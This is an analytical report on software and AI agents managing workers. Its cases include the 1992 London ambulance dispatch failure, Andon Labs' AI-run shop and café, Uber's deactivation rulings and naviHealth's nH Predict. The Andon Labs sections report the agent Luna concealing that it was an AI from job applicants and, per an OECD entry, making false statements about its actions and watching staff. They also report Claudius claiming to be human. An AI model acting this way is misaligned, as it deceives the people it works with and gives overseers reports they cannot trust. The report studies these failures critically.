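A worker who departs from an instruction without telling anyone solves his own problem but leaves the fault in place, and he may also leave a false record. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study of drivers who marked deliveries as failed without having attempted them. They did this more at addresses where earlier attempts had failed, where the customer was unlikely to complain, or where the next day looked more promising. Someone reading the records would conclude that the customers had been out, even if the real problem was that the route had too many stops.

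Amazon warehouse workers told Cheon and Erickson about tricks such as logging out to avoid a bad route. These tricks hide faults in the same way, because the data show only that someone completed the route.

*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), a study in *Human Relations*, uses 37 interviews with managers at platforms to examine whether platform workers who resist the systems that direct them inadvertently strengthen those systems. This might happen if, for example, couriers found a way to decline bad orders without a penalty. The platform could study how they did it and close the loophole without learning why the orders were bad.

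In July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing software to decide where people should work in a warehouse, and that some managers kept bypassing it. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, they complained that it recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in parcels, or pulled workers away from urgent areas. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more of the company's side. In internal documents, Amazon acknowledged that some sites had too many staff or hid hours by altering time records, which supports what Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had said. Amazon also argued that it can't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforces the recommendations, and named enforcement as the goal for 2026.

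Drecksler's *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* includes Amazon's reply that the story's premise was wrong. The company said it was only testing the software in a handful of American warehouses, to inform managers' judgement rather than replace it.

The argument about measurement is half right. If a manager keeps three extra people and the shift goes well, nobody finds out whether the smaller team would have coped. But Amazon would have the same problem if it enforced every recommendation, because it couldn't tell whether the manager's larger team would have done better. The car-parts retailer avoided this problem by following the tool in some randomly chosen stores and the merchants in the others.

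A company can also learn from workers' departures from a system's directions without asking anyone to report them. Amazon's delivery drivers often leave the routes its software computes, so the company released routes that experienced drivers had actually taken for a public contest. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that contestants had to match the drivers' order of stops, rather than find the shortest route, on 3,072 routes they hadn't seen. Drivers start from a computed route and adjust it as they go, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). The hope was to find an algorithm whose routes are efficient and which drivers are happy to follow.

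This gives drivers limited influence over the software. The data show that a driver skipped a street, but not why. He may have known about the school, or he may have preferred the nearest stop, as the couriers in Shanghai did. A model that copies him will learn either habit.

Records of individual departures also can't settle complaints about a pattern. One crew member interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted to know why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar. Any one of those assignments might have been reasonable, and swapping places for a morning wouldn't have answered the question. The crew member would once have asked a manager, but workers in these jobs said they now had fewer conversations with managers and colleagues, and so fewer chances to find out whether others had noticed the same thing.

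### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service let software choose which ambulance to send to most emergencies. For months before that, staff had used much of the same software in a "semi-manual" way. They took calls with its help and received printed copies. An allocator in each of three divisions could correct a vehicle's recorded position or status and override the software's suggestion.

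The software badly needed correcting. It worked well only if it had accurate information about where nearly every ambulance was and what each crew was doing, and during the trials it often didn't. Radio messages failed to arrive, and crews pressed the wrong status buttons or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. For a time, an error in a formula also stopped the software from identifying every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

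At 7 a.m. on 26 October the Service switched to the full system, rearranged the control room, removed the paper backup, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the allocations the system proposed. If an ambulance was less than 11 minutes away, some call takers could send it themselves on the software's recommendation.

According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), staff could cope with the errors at first, when there were few calls. As calls increased, the software had wrong information about more and more vehicles, and the new arrangements made it extremely difficult for staff to correct it. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one that wasn't the closest. It also produced "exception messages", warnings that somebody had to resolve by hand, and each unresolved warning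 generated more. The lists grew so long that urgent items scrolled off the top of the screen. People who were waiting rang again, which added to the queue, and on 26 October the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes.

At one stage staff cleared the list of warnings to speed the system up, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. An instruction to keep radio conversation to a minimum helped more data messages reach the crews, but it also meant that nobody corrected the wrong allocations by voice.

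The Service carried fewer patients on the two days than its daily average for the month, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. The inquiry also found that the computer system was functioning in the same way before and during the failure. London is therefore an unusually good comparison, because response times became far worse when the people working with the same software lost most of their ability to correct it. It isn't a clean experiment, because the Service changed the layout of the room on the same day and had too few people answering calls.

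Warnings had reached the organisation long before. Staff had filed 1,513 fault reports through the Service's formal procedure by 26 October. Of these, 81 were still open, including two that the Service classed as causing severe degradation. In March its systems manager had written in a review that the radio software was failing almost daily and that nobody had tested the communications under load. The inquiry found no evidence that the project's managers acted on the review, and the board, which had asked for it, never received it. In an interview summarised by Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), the head of the inquiry criticised managers for not listening to what staff had observed.

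The crews' workarounds made the trouble harder to diagnose. Stations were used to choosing which ambulance to send, and some apparently kept doing so by sending a different vehicle or not reporting their status. This was partly a reasonable response to a system that kept sending crews far from their base, but each unreported change gave the software another wrong position. Managers constantly blamed the system's problems on wilful misuse, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it would have been just one of many causes.

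The press linked several deaths to the delays, but the inquiry stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

On the afternoon of 27 October the Service went back to the semi-manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and locked up. Three weeks earlier a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and the memory had run out. The backup computer didn't take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers attached. No one in the control room could have predicted this fault. But the staff listened to the recordings of the night's calls, made sure they had accounted for every one, and carried on with paper and the telephone.

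## What happens when an AI agent is the manager?

Ambulance crews in London could not ask the dispatch software why it had sent them across the city, or tell it that the choice made no sense. An AI agent that runs on a language model (a program trained to produce text) can write instructions in ordinary sentences, give reasons, answer objections and bargain over pay. A picker who finds aisle 14 blocked could tell the agent, and it might send him somewhere else within seconds.

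The same ability makes new mistakes possible. A language model can produce a plausible sentence whether or not it is true, so it may tell a worker that a delivery is on its way when nobody has ordered one. Scheduling software may hold a wrong figure, but it won't generate a false assurance like that. An agent's explanations of its own decisions may also be untrue. If it refuses a day's leave, the reason it gives the worker may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

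An AI manager can also stop applying a rule. A rota program checks every shift in its database against the same rules, but a language model works from a limited amount of text, made up of its instructions, recent messages and any notes the surrounding software has fetched. If a rule is missing from that text, the model won't apply it, even if it wrote the rule itself. This happened at a small shop in San Francisco.

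### A shop with $100,000

The startup Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. It worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's staff lunchroom. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With a better model and better tools, it mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

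In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs took a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna internet access, a corporate card and a budget of $100,000, and told it to set up a shop and run it at a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It runs the shop through email, a phone line, the card and security cameras. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

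Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026). When the shop opened, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." Day to day, though, AI directs the work in nearly every respect. Andon Labs sets the goal and can stop the experiment, but Luna assigns tasks, draws up shifts and judges the workers. Luna also does the job of the floor manager, who in the warehouses could still hear an excuse and correct a record.

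*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, answers a reader who had asked for logs that separate the human decisions from the AI's. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board". The post adds that in one week Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule without asking anyone first. This may well be accurate, but the post doesn't provide the logs the reader asked for, and descriptions written by this kind of system are the ones that most need logs to check them against.

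### Hired after one phone call

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience.

The AI agent sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. A human recruiter might hide an awkward fact for the same reason, but this one affects how an applicant should treat everything else she hears on the call. If she knows she is talking to a language model, she can ask a person to confirm the hours and pay in writing.

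A person would have noticed most of Luna's early mistakes at once. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 up for sale. When it needed a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on Yelp, a business directory. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

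An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and used its position to watch the staff. An AI system wrote the summary, which gives few details, so it is weak evidence of how serious either problem was. The cameras still matter, because they could let a model monitor far more than a warehouse scanner, which records only scans and the gaps between them. A model that can interpret images could comment on anything an employee does in view of a camera, without anyone deciding in advance what it should look for.

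### Arguing with the boss

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's odder purchases.

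These workers caught the mistakes easily and, unlike the picker, could explain them to Mona, the system that had made them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had good epistemic access, and talking to Mona also gave them some causal power. But Mona had ordered the eggs without asking anyone who had seen the kitchen, so the workers objected only after the eggs had arrived, when all they could stop was the plan to cook them.

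An agent that listens to objections can also give way to bad ones. Staff talked Claudius into selling its tungsten cubes at a loss. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another vending machine that Andon Labs helped to set up, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock. A scanner that enforces targets without exceptions is unfair to pickers with valid reasons for missing them, but workers can't persuade it to change a target.

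Being able to talk to the agent also doesn't help when it is offline. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, went to Andon Market in June to buy something. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and speaking to Luna, but Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash, a card or an online payment. The two visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent them payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they had bought arrived broken.

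The employee at Andon Market could see two willing customers and knew what they wanted. With a cash box and permission to use it, the employee would have solved the problem in a minute, but they had no control over the one step that had failed. Mona's mistakes in the Stockholm café did less harm than they might have because the baristas there still controlled the cooking.

### Seventeen late arrivals

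Six days before the hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under it, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

A program that simply counted late arrivals would have reacted early. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. The written warning was due by that shift if all nine fell within 30 days and the employee had no accepted excuse.

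Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report. On one shift the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time the employee said they were going to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

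Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company eventually stepped in, and the review went as follows.

| Step | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Andon Labs' staff | Told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" |
| 2 | Luna | Found the rule and proposed a warning |
| 3 | Andon Labs' staff | Pointed out that formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place |
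| 4 | Luna | Went through the full record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative |
| 5 | Andon Labs' staff | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

The reports differ on the warning and the dismissal. TechFeed says that Luna first proposed only a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* call the warning formal. Barmann says that Luna informed the employee and the other staff, but The Next Web says that people carried out the dismissal. Both accounts of the dismissal could be true if Luna sent the messages and Andon Labs ended the contract.

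In its post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. It also admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act. "Fired" overstates Luna's role, because people started the review, supplied a fact that changed its outcome and made the final decision. Software had already helped to end people's work through the idle-time records in warehouses and deactivation on gig platforms. Luna's case was new because an agent had written the rule, managed the person and argued for the dismissal.

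Barmann suspects that the humans led Luna to its decision. The question about the "right fit" does hint at an answer, but Luna still proposed only a warning in response, so it wasn't just agreeing with whatever Andon Labs seemed to want. Luna then learned from the second message that the employee had already received a written warning, which might change a human manager's mind too. Andon Labs could test how much the wording mattered by repeating the exercise with a neutral question, such as how attendance had been that month.

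The prompting weakens the final review, because people who have twice pushed a case forward are in a poor position to notice that it has gone too far. The episode also does not fit the company's stated policy. According to Ynetnews, Andon Labs says its managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson did not think this was such a decision, and the managers intervened because Luna was doing nothing.

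### Replaying the decision

Andon Labs then gave the same case to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. In a further test, the older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. OpenAI's critics had accused GPT-4o of *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user, which may be why it was lenient.

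Three runs are too few to say much about any single model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of refusing in all three runs, and one that recommends it 80 per cent of the time has about an even chance of recommending it in all three. The replays also measure agreement rather than error, because nobody has established that dismissal was the right answer. A model that makes a firm decision when given the records might, like Luna, never have looked for them.

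Differences between models still matter to the staff because Andon Labs can change the model behind Luna without changing the name. The Next Web says Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star says Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published in December, shows a tablet in the shop that lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2. If models differ as much as the replays suggest, a change of model could make a lenient boss strict overnight, even if the handbook stayed the same.

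### Choosing a replacement

Luna did worse at finding a successor. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the qualifications. The seven models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. They treated a long list of short jobs as broad experience.

Andon Labs then reminded the models how the dismissed employee had behaved. In 18 of the 21 runs, they chose to check references before hiring. In the real case, Luna tried but couldn't reach any of the referees, yet it went ahead with a paid trial shift and recommended the candidate again. The models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then made at least one successful reference check a condition of the job. Nobody could complete one, so the candidate wasn't hired.

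Luna identified the check it needed, failed to complete it and carried on as if the result didn't matter, though we don't know that the candidate would have been a bad employee. A second AI model adds little if it misses the same problems as the first, and one would probably not have helped here, since nearly all the models made the same choice. In Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, a second model stopped most of the dangerous commands that people had approved.

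The replays would be more informative if Andon Labs had also included a strong candidate and an obviously unsuitable one, much as Anthropic planted a command that every tester should have refused. Without those comparisons, we can't tell whether the models misjudged this candidate or would recommend almost anybody.

### Would a human manager have done better?

Petersson says that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. That is plausible, but it is his judgement, because the experiment has no second shop with the same stock, staff and budget under a human manager. A fair comparison would also need to count mistaken dismissals, since a manager who dismisses people quickly will get rid of more employees who had a good reason for being late, as well as more unreliable ones.

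The evidence for leniency is fairly consistent. In an earlier post about Luna and Mona, Andon Labs reported that the two agents had approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings over 27 unexcused late arrivals. This is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's statement that Luna spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training, unless the earlier post covers a different period. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' explanation is that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting without a prompt. On that view, Luna was lenient because it was responding to the employee's messages without the handbook in front of it.

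Leniency can also harm workers. Luna approved a schedule that had someone working seven days a week, which is tiring for that person and may break California labour law. Any legal risk falls on Andon Labs as the employer.

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 over about five months. Ynetnews reports that Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense. The lateness can explain very little of the fall. If all 17 late arrivals had kept the shop closed for an hour each, it would have had to lose about $2,280 in each of those hours to account for the whole amount. Unnecessary orders are a likelier cause, and a new shop normally spends money on stock and decoration before it earns any. Most of the money must have gone on things other than lateness, although the OECD's other entry on the shop, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), carries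 a headline that links the dismissal to the losses.

Some employees told reporters that working for an AI manager was "nauseating" and "disgusting". Ynetnews doesn't say how many felt this way, and the staff is tiny. Still, their reaction shows that people may object to an AI boss even when it is kinder than a human one would be. Petersson told Inc. that companies increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. The replays are consistent with a move towards firmer decisions, but they don't show ruthlessness, since many human managers would also dismiss someone who came late to three-quarters of their shifts.

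### Who can change the rules

The baristas could argue with Mona about eggs, but arguing about a single order doesn't change how the agent places orders. Wikipedia's volunteer editors did help change how a much simpler program worked. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, which looked for vandalism, caught about 70 per cent of it and sometimes overruled people's edits. Editors objected to its judgements during weeks of public debate over whether to approve it, and its developers refined the rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it.

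The editors had two advantages over Luna's staff. They could object before the bot had permission to run, and none of them depended on it for a wage. Luna hires employees by telephone and has already written the handbook by the time they start.

Andon Labs is now working with the AI company Reflection on a test that should make it easier to see how much of the work people do. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's model Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office. Beam manages stock and deliveries, and employees can message it to request items or argue about prices. Controls outside the model cap its spending and require a person to approve bank transfers. These controls may stop a bad decision before it has any effect, so the evaluators measure what Beam attempts as well as what happens.

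They also plan to count the human interventions and sort them by type. For Luna's dismissal of an employee and the search for a replacement, the count would include the instruction to find the handbook, the reminder about earlier warnings, the reminder of the employee's conduct, the final review and the demand for a reference.

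## Do human reviewers correct automated decisions or only confirm them?

Andon Labs' staff reviewed Luna's recommendation before they dismissed the employee who kept arriving late. Many companies also have a person review the workers, posts or insurance claims that software flags before deciding what to do about them. The reviewer may correct the software's mistakes or only approve them.

AI can also direct the reviewer's own work. For example, a reviewer at a delivery platform might check couriers whom the platform's software has flagged for suspected fraud. The software chooses which cases she sees, gives her two minutes for each, and scores her on how often her decisions match its own. She is formally in charge of the software's decisions, but it directs her work just as software directs the picker's.

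Scoring reviewers on how often they agree with the software is the worst part of this arrangement. If one flag in ten is wrong, a reviewer who never makes a mistake agrees with the software in 90 cases out of 100, while a colleague who confirms every flag without reading it agrees in all 100. If the platform requires 95 per cent agreement, the accurate reviewer can keep her job only by closing the accounts of five couriers she knows are innocent in every 100 cases.

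### What Uber's risk team did

The best-known case about such reviewers concerns four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal. Uber told them it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or heard their side.

Uber's defence was that people had made the decisions. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of the company's operational risk team in Krakow, Poland, considered the case.

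On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's finding that there were "humans in the loop" at Uber, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. The company gave no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. According to the claimants' account in the AI Incident Database, Uber also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear.

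The court found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show that the reviewers did more than confirm the software's decisions. It didn't observe the reviewers at work or count how often they disagreed with it. The case was also about the drivers' right to information, so the ruling doesn't establish that the drivers were innocent of fraud.

The court decided two related cases on the same day, in which six drivers sought data from Uber and three sought data from Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. Across the three cases, the court treated several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, according to a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

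BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that three of the four drivers who had lost their accounts won their claims for information, while the fourth hadn't sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse. Uber had to tell the three which factors it had used in the decision and, in general terms, how much weight each had. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber still hadn't done so for two drivers. The drivers' union ADCU reports the penalties for the delay in its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

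The argument has since moved from account closures to everyday management. In a 2026 collective claim against Uber, the foundation WIE International alleges that the company unlawfully lets software alone assign rides and set drivers' pay for each one.

### How often platforms reverse a deactivation

Uber's missing numbers would have shown how often its reviewers disagreed with the software. Outsiders mostly have to rely on appeals and surveys, which do not measure that.

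Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this to indicate a high error rate, though it warns that its sample doesn't represent other workers.

The survey could overstate the problem. Some people who lost their accounts for good will have left gig work, so a survey of platform workers is likely to miss them and include too many who got their accounts back. It could also understate the problem, because some of the workers who never cleared their names may have been innocent. They generally had to appeal through the app or by email to call-centre staff, who had little authority to overturn a decision even if they recognised a mistake.

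Drivers often lack the information they need to help a reviewer. In a California survey reported in the Asian Law Caucus's *Deactivation crisis among CA rideshare drivers*, 30 per cent of deactivated drivers said Uber or Lyft had given them no reason. Forty per cent of the drivers Uber deactivated and 16 per cent of those Lyft deactivated said the company hadn't told them enough about how to appeal. A driver who doesn't know which trip looked fraudulent can't send the receipt or dashcam video that would explain it.

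An Uber spokesperson says the company resolves 99 per cent of appeals within three days. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* contrasts this with the case of McDougall, a courier who waited several months before Uber Eats took him back. In the meantime, he earned 70 per cent of his previous income by working overtime for another app. Fast answers matter to people in his position, but a quick decision may mean that nobody looked at the evidence.

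According to *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Seattle introduced a stronger form of review in 2021, when it became the first place in the United States to give rideshare drivers a legal right to challenge a deactivation through arbitration. A study from Washington State found that platforms overturned 80 per cent of deactivations on appeal.

Two groups in New York report almost opposite success rates for drivers who appeal against deactivation. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey by AALDEF, an Asian American legal defence organisation, in which 95 per cent of the 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal said they had failed. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened. The Guild's president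 suggested that some kind of fraud had affected the survey.

Both figures could still be roughly right. The guild counts the cases it opened, and it may open mostly those it expects to win. The survey also includes drivers who contacted Uber on their own.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Washington figure covers only the deactivations that drivers appealed, and drivers who know they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal. The share of all deactivations that are mistakes may therefore be lower than 80 per cent.

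Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 100 of them appeal, and the platform reverses 80 of those 100 deactivations. Assume also that the appeal reviewers are always right. The table gives three situations that would each produce these numbers.

| Wrong deactivations | Wrongly deactivated drivers who appeal | Rightly deactivated drivers who appeal | Reversal rate | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
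| 80 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 920 | 80% | 8% |
| 200 | 80 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 80% | 20% |
| 800 | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 80% | 80% |

More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *c* the share of correct decisions that people appeal. Then the reversal rate is

*e* *w* / (*e* *w* + (1 − *e*) *c*)

This equals the error rate *e* only if people are equally likely to appeal correct and wrong decisions. A platform can usually count how many people appeal, but it can't calculate *w* or *c* without finding out which decisions were wrong, including those that nobody challenged.

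Appeal reviewers also make mistakes. They may reinstate a driver who committed fraud because the evidence is thin, or reject an innocent driver's appeal because they see only what the first reviewer saw. A reviewer may also reverse a decision because a document arrived later, in which case the original decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

If platforms overturn four in five of the decisions that drivers challenge, the first review let through many decisions that they won't defend. But that rate can't be applied to drivers who never appealed.

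### Fifty seconds for each task

Some people review material all day. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has flagged them. Data workers label and check the material companies use to train AI.

A 2026 report by the Aapti Institute, produced with Germany's development agency GIZ, is based on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations about this work, mainly in Africa and Asia. Software often sends the tasks in a queue, and a worker must finish one before the next appears. The software also measures speed and accuracy, and a poor result can lead to a warning or removal from the job. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task. Another said moderators couldn't skip any of their "tickets".

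At 50 seconds each, a worker handles 72 tasks an hour, or 576 in eight hours without a break. That is more than enough time to recognise an advertisement for fake watches, but much too little to watch a ten-minute video or judge a joke that is a threat in one dialect and harmless in another. If the limit applies to each task rather than to the average, she can't use time left over from easy tasks on harder ones. If she also can't skip tasks, she has to decide about the joke even if she doesn't understand it.

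The effect of an accuracy score depends on the answer key. If experienced moderators have studied the posts carefully and agreed on the answers, the score rewards careful reading. If the key is the software's own labels, the score measures agreement with the software, and a moderator loses points for correcting it. A participant in one consultation said that workers weren't allowed a single mistake. Under a rule that strict, it would be sensible for moderators to guess the answer in the key rather than judge the post themselves.

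Moderators may also have to watch footage of violence or child sexual abuse, and a fixed pace exposes them to more of it. This harms them and may also impair their judgement. Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control is hard to meet after a day of watching such material.

These accounts come from individual interviews, so they don't show how common such limits are. Some firms work differently. At one, people assigned the tasks and workers chose their projects. At another, a worker under strain was able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter load, which isn't possible with a queue unless someone builds in a way to do it.

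### Within 1 per cent of the prediction

The most detailed account of reviewers under pressure to agree with software comes from American health insurance. In a 2023 series for the news site STAT, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth manages care for older people who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay and are covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public Medicare insurance.

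NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients, and predicts how many days she will need in a nursing home. A case manager runs the algorithm, assembles the medical records and decides whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. A doctor employed by naviHealth makes the final decision.

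According to internal documents, case managers had a target of keeping their patients' total stay within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. Ross and Herman describe a case manager with 27 patients, one of whom had a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the 1 per cent target would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. To give one patient five extra days, the case manager would have to get others out earlier than predicted.

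The target may be looser than it sounds because it counts "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. Those stays presumably leave more days for other patients. The 2022 goal didn't mention short stays, so the change from 3 to 1 per cent may not have been as sharp as it looks.

Three former case managers told the reporters that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, and that the company refused most of their requests for more days. One of them, Amber Lynch, wanted more time for a 78-year-old man who couldn't climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. She later lost her job for missing her performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork.

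UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages employees to do so. It says doctors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1 per cent target is one of several performance measures and doesn't apply to any individual patient's care. The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The claim that the target changed decisions relies mainly on three people, one of whom the company had fired.

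But the target could influence the doctors' decisions even if nobody applied it to them, because they depend on case managers to assemble the file and argue for more care. If a case manager keeps quiet to meet her target, the doctor may never learn that the person who spoke to the patient disagreed with the algorithm. When case managers did speak up, the doctors deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

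In 2019 an algorithm called nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days earlier, a naviHealth doctor had reviewed the case and cited the 16.6 days in arguing that she had recovered enough to leave. Her medical notes recorded severe pain, and she couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

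The doctor seems to have used the software's prediction as evidence in a decision that was supposed to check that prediction. Using it this way adds nothing to the prediction itself, though we can't tell from one case how often this happened.

### What the courts have decided so far

In November 2023, Gene Lokken's family and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The complaint alleges that the nH Predict model replaced doctors' judgement and that the company disciplined employees who departed from it. According to The Hospitalist, NaviHealth said the suit had no merit and that it doesn't use the model to decide coverage.

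The judge has thrown out several claims because federal law overrides them, but has let two contract claims go ahead. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and so, in effect, on whether its human review was real.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The company must also produce records on how care coordinators and medical directors have been evaluated, paid and disciplined since November 2017. It does not have to produce the source code. The court explicitly postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

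The same order cites an investigation by Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court did not make this finding itself. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it could also mean that UnitedHealth had previously paid for unnecessarily long stays. Ross and Herman say nursing homes had profited from such stays for decades.

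In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to represent other patients and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and invited both sides to propose later deadlines, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

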